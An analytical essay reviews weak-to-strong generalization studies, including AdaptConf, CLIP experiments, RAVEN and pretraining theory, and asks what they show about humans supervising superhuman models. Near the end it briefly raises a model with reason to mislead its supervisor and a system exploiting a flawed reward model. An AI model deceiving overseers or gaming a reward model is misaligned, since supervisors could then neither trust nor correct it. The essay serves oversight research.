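Guo and colleagues call their work a "substantial step forward" in understanding how human-level expertise and superhuman AI can interact, and they list no limitations. Burns and colleagues were more cautious about the original study. They described their methods as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet, since none worked in every setting. They listed several ways their experiments differ from supervising a superhuman model, and concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to such models without further work.

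Differences in how the teams ran the two sets of experiments affect what we can conclude about supervision from the vision results, even though the experiments look alike.

### What the student already knows

OpenAI expected weak labels to draw out abilities that the student had gained in pretraining. But five of Guo's seven tests with weak labels alone used CIFAR-100 students that started from random weights, so they had no such abilities. These students still beat their teachers and recovered between 58% and 89% of the gap, so something else must have helped them.

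One of OpenAI's smaller experiments suggests that how much a student improves on its teacher depends on whether it can learn the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's features for science questions, using two kinds of weak labels with the same accuracy. The first kind came from a teacher that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. The team made the second kind by flipping correct labels at random. Random errors follow no pattern that a student can learn, and with enough examples they largely cancel out, so the student became much more accurate than its labels.

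A small image network's mistakes are probably somewhere between random and fully predictable. A larger network can correct the less predictable ones, even without prior knowledge. This helps with image classification, but would help much less with mistakes that human supervisors make consistently.

Guo's two tests with a ViT-B transformer are closer to OpenAI's argument, because the transformer had learned from unlabelled ImageNet images before it saw any weak labels. But the team didn't train a randomly initialised ViT-B on the same weak labels, so we can't tell how much the pretraining contributed.

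*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later focused on that question, analysing a simplified task in which the student has to find a hidden direction v* in d-dimensional space. The correct answer for an input x is f(v*·x), where f is a fixed curve. The teacher uses a somewhat wrong direction, and the student learns from the teacher's answers.

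When d is large, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to v*, with a correlation of roughly 1/√d. For the difficult tasks that the theory covers, this is too little for training to build on, and the student fails even with true labels. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to v*, and the teacher's bias is small enough, training on the weak labels brings the student closer still. As training continues, the upper bound on the student's expected squared distance from v* approaches:

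7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ sets the size of the training steps, G bounds the noise in them, μ measures how strongly the loss pulls the student towards v*, and φ bounds the teacher's bias. Smaller steps reduce the first term but not the second, which quadruples when the teacher's bias doubles. Even a well-pretrained student therefore has no guarantee of reaching its ceiling.

This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-100 results. The theory concerns tasks that a randomly initialised student can't learn even from true labels, whereas Guo's students learned CIFAR-100 from true labels without difficulty. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pretraining in some settings, and they limit their claim about pretraining's importance to language models.

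They tested that claim on 154 saved stages of pretraining for the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 for OLMo-7B. They trained the model at each stage to predict which answers people prefer, using labels from a model with about one billion parameters. Pythia did not benefit for roughly the first 15 stages, then improved and eventually levelled off.

The early failures are partly a product of the design. The team froze each network and trained only a linear layer on top, so a barely pretrained model, "strong" only in size, had few useful features to work with, whatever labels it received. A more informative result is that the student's success closely tracked how well a linear classifier could read the intended concept from its features (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on judgements of harmlessness). The success of human supervision would then depend on whether pretraining has made a concept such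 as honesty easy to read from the model's features, which accuracy on image classes doesn't measure.

### Labels for images the teacher has not seen

OpenAI split each language dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other. It also kept related examples, such as questions that shared a premise, in the same half. Guo and colleagues don't describe such a split, so their teachers probably labelled images they had already trained on, though only the code could confirm this.

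Suppose a teacher gets 72% of new images right but 90% of the images it trained on. If the student trains on the same images as the teacher, about one in ten of the teacher's top labels will be wrong, compared with more than one in four on new images. PGR would still use 72% as the teacher's score, so the student would seem to have overcome errors that were mostly absent from its training data. Human supervisors of a superhuman model wouldn't have this advantage, because they would be judging work whose answers they had never seen.

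Later work suggests that the basic effect doesn't depend on reusing images. Jeon and colleagues trained AlexNet on the ImageNet training set and had it label validation images, which it had not trained on. AlexNet scored 54.90%, and the ceiling was 74.49%. The student, a linear classifier on a frozen DINO transformer, reached 66.83% with plain training on the weak labels, 67.88% with AdaptConf and 68.26% with OpenAI's loss.

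AdaptConf's PGR was about 66%, close to the 68% from Guo's ImageNet test, even though AlexNet is a much weaker teacher. Jeon and colleagues report using the original implementation of both confidence losses, so the mismatch between Guo's printed formula and its explanation shouldn't affect this comparison. But a linear classifier can't change the student's features, so we can't tell from this experiment how much Guo's fully trained students gained from reused images.

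### An independent test with CLIP

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested AdaptConf more broadly. Their student was CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the web, and the teachers were ResNet and ViT image classifiers. The main dataset, DomainNet, has 345 object classes in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches.

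For each style, the team trained a teacher on the training images with true labels. The teacher then labelled 80% of the test images, which were new to it, and the student learned from most of these. The remaining 20% should have been the final test, but the paper describes testing on the whole test set, which would include images the student trained on. This may be only a notation error.

The table gives average accuracy over the six styles for methods that train a linear probe on CLIP's features, and for Li's own method. The teacher and ceiling averages and the PGR figures are calculated from the paper's accuracies.

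| | Average accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teachers | 58.47% | – |
| OpenAI's loss | 54.01% | −55% |
| AdaptConf | 60.69% | 28% |
| Plain KD | 61.07% | 32% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 64.74% | 78% |
| Strong ceiling | 66.54% | – |

AdaptConf did much better than OpenAI's loss but slightly worse than plain distillation. With OpenAI's loss, the student fell far below its teacher on two styles, scoring 18.37% against 31.71% on infographics and 30.59% against 46.70% on quick drawings. Li and colleagues note that CLIP is poor at recognising quick drawings without further training, and a loss that reinforces the student's own predictions can do harm when those predictions are bad. With AdaptConf, the student reached 47.80% on the drawings. That supports Guo's argument against applying one fixed weight to every image, although plain distillation, which has no confidence term, also avoided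 the problem.

On photographs, AdaptConf left the student at 83.84% accuracy, below its teacher's 85.10%. All seven of the other established combinations of loss and tuning method also left the student below its teacher. The ceiling was only 85.34%, so the student had almost nothing to gain from its teacher and could easily lose accuracy by copying errors. In practice this would be hard to notice, because without true labels nobody can measure the ceiling or tell whether the student is worse than its teacher.

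Li's own method, class prototype learning, represents each class by a vector. The vector starts as CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns an image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's features. Training adjusts the vectors so that CLIP's predictions match the teacher's soft labels, using the ordinary distillation loss. The best method in the comparison therefore changed which part of the student to train, not the loss. It scored 3.67 points higher than plain distillation with a linear probe, while AdaptConf, which uses a more elaborate loss, scored 0.38 points lower.

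AdaptConf did better on OfficeHome, a second dataset with four styles. It beat the other older methods there, with a reported average of 73.20% when the team tuned CLIP's text prompts, against 71.02% for plain distillation. With a linear probe it reached 71.45%. The paper's averages for this dataset don't quite match its scores for the separate styles, which put AdaptConf's best result at about 73.7%, but the methods rank the same either way.

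Li and colleagues also varied the teacher on DomainNet's clip art. The teachers' accuracies ranged from 51.33% to 69.47%, but the students trained with AdaptConf and a linear probe all finished between 66.95% and 71.42%. The weakest teacher's student recovered 68% of the performance gap, compared with only 41% for the strongest teacher's student. Guo's CIFAR-100 students, by contrast, recovered less of the gap as it widened.

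Pretraining plausibly explains the difference. CLIP's features already separate many of the classes, so even a poor teacher can show which distinctions matter, whereas a student that starts from random weights has to learn those distinctions from the labels. The CLIP result is more encouraging for OpenAI's idea than the CIFAR-100 results, although it comes from only one style of image and five teachers.

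### When the images are unfamiliar to the teacher

In all these tests, the teacher labelled images similar to those it had trained on, but supervisors of a superhuman model would often have to judge unfamiliar work. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different kind of machine.

They simulated this with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The teacher, AlexNet, was trained on clean ImageNet pictures but had to label corrupted ones. The student was a linear classifier on a frozen DINO ResNet-50. With clean pictures, plain weak-to-strong training in one version of the experiment recovered 74% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and what the student could reach with true labels. With corrupted pictures, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions, averaged over two versions. On images with altered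 contrast, AlexNet scored about 9% and the student could have reached 52% with true labels, but the weak labels recovered less than 3% of that gap.

AdaptConf helped little with more natural changes in the data. Jeon and colleagues tested it on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Its average PGR was 2.4%, compared with 2.8% for OpenAI's loss and 1.8% for plain training. On the satellite images, the student performed slightly worse than its teacher.

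Their own method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much to rely on each. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree, with the teachers weighted equally. Training then alternates between updating the student and reweighting the teachers, giving more weight to those whose labels better match the student's predictions. With three teachers, average PGR was 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for a simple average of the teachers' predictions.

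The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, even though it had no true labels to identify that teacher. The team's explanation assumes that the teachers' combined prediction is usually close to the best teacher's. If most teachers shared a mistake, the same process could favour it. In the main experiments, the teachers differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture how much human supervisors differ. Even with RAVEN, most of the gap remained.

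### From accuracy to intent and honesty

Burns and colleagues identified pretraining leakage as one of two main ways in which their experiments might be easier than supervising a superhuman model. The human-written text used to pretrain their language models probably included many of the test tasks, at least indirectly. A superhuman ability might never appear in such text, which could make it harder to draw out.

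Vision experiments have the advantage that the student can be pretrained without class labels, as the DINO models in OpenAI's image experiment and Guo's ViT-B were. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore had to draw on features that the networks had learned without being given the answers. CLIP is a less clean case because it learned from text that people wrote about images. Guo's experiments with true labels lose this advantage because they train the student on the correct answers.

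The other difference, imitation saliency, is harder to reproduce with image classifiers. A future model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it on their own judgements, it could learn to reproduce their answers, including the mistakes, instead of giving its own better ones. Guo's student models had no comparable earlier training in predicting a small network's errors.

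OpenAI tested an extreme case of easy copying by adding the teacher's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is [correct/incorrect]. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Guo and colleagues ran no similar test. A vision test could print the teacher's chosen class in a corner of each image to see whether AdaptConf still helps when copying is easy.

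People can also specify fairly easily what they want from an image classifier, which is the right class from a fixed list. There is no such list for judging whether a piece of code is safe or follows the user's intentions. Accuracy also differs from honesty, which Burns and colleagues define as a model reporting what it believes, whether or not the report is true. Higher accuracy on ImageNet shows that more of a network's useful features affect its answers, but it isn't evidence about a model that has a reason to mislead its supervisor. OpenAI's plan assumes that pretrained models won't be deceptive in this way before alignment training begins, and the team says such assumptions still need checking.

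The plan also requires more of the trained student than Guo's tests measured. Ideally, developers would turn an ability such as recognising unsafe code into a reward model and train another AI system to score well on it. That system might find unusual outputs that the reward model wrongly rates highly. A classifier that is right on 80% of ordinary images could still be easy to exploit, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether their students could be exploited in this way.

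In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had reached a PGR of 0.97 on small language models, against 0.23 for human researchers. But calculating PGR requires true labels, so people and agents can search for high-scoring methods only on tasks with known answers, and those methods may not work as well on other tasks. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, which let them test whether the methods still worked on a larger model and on new tasks.
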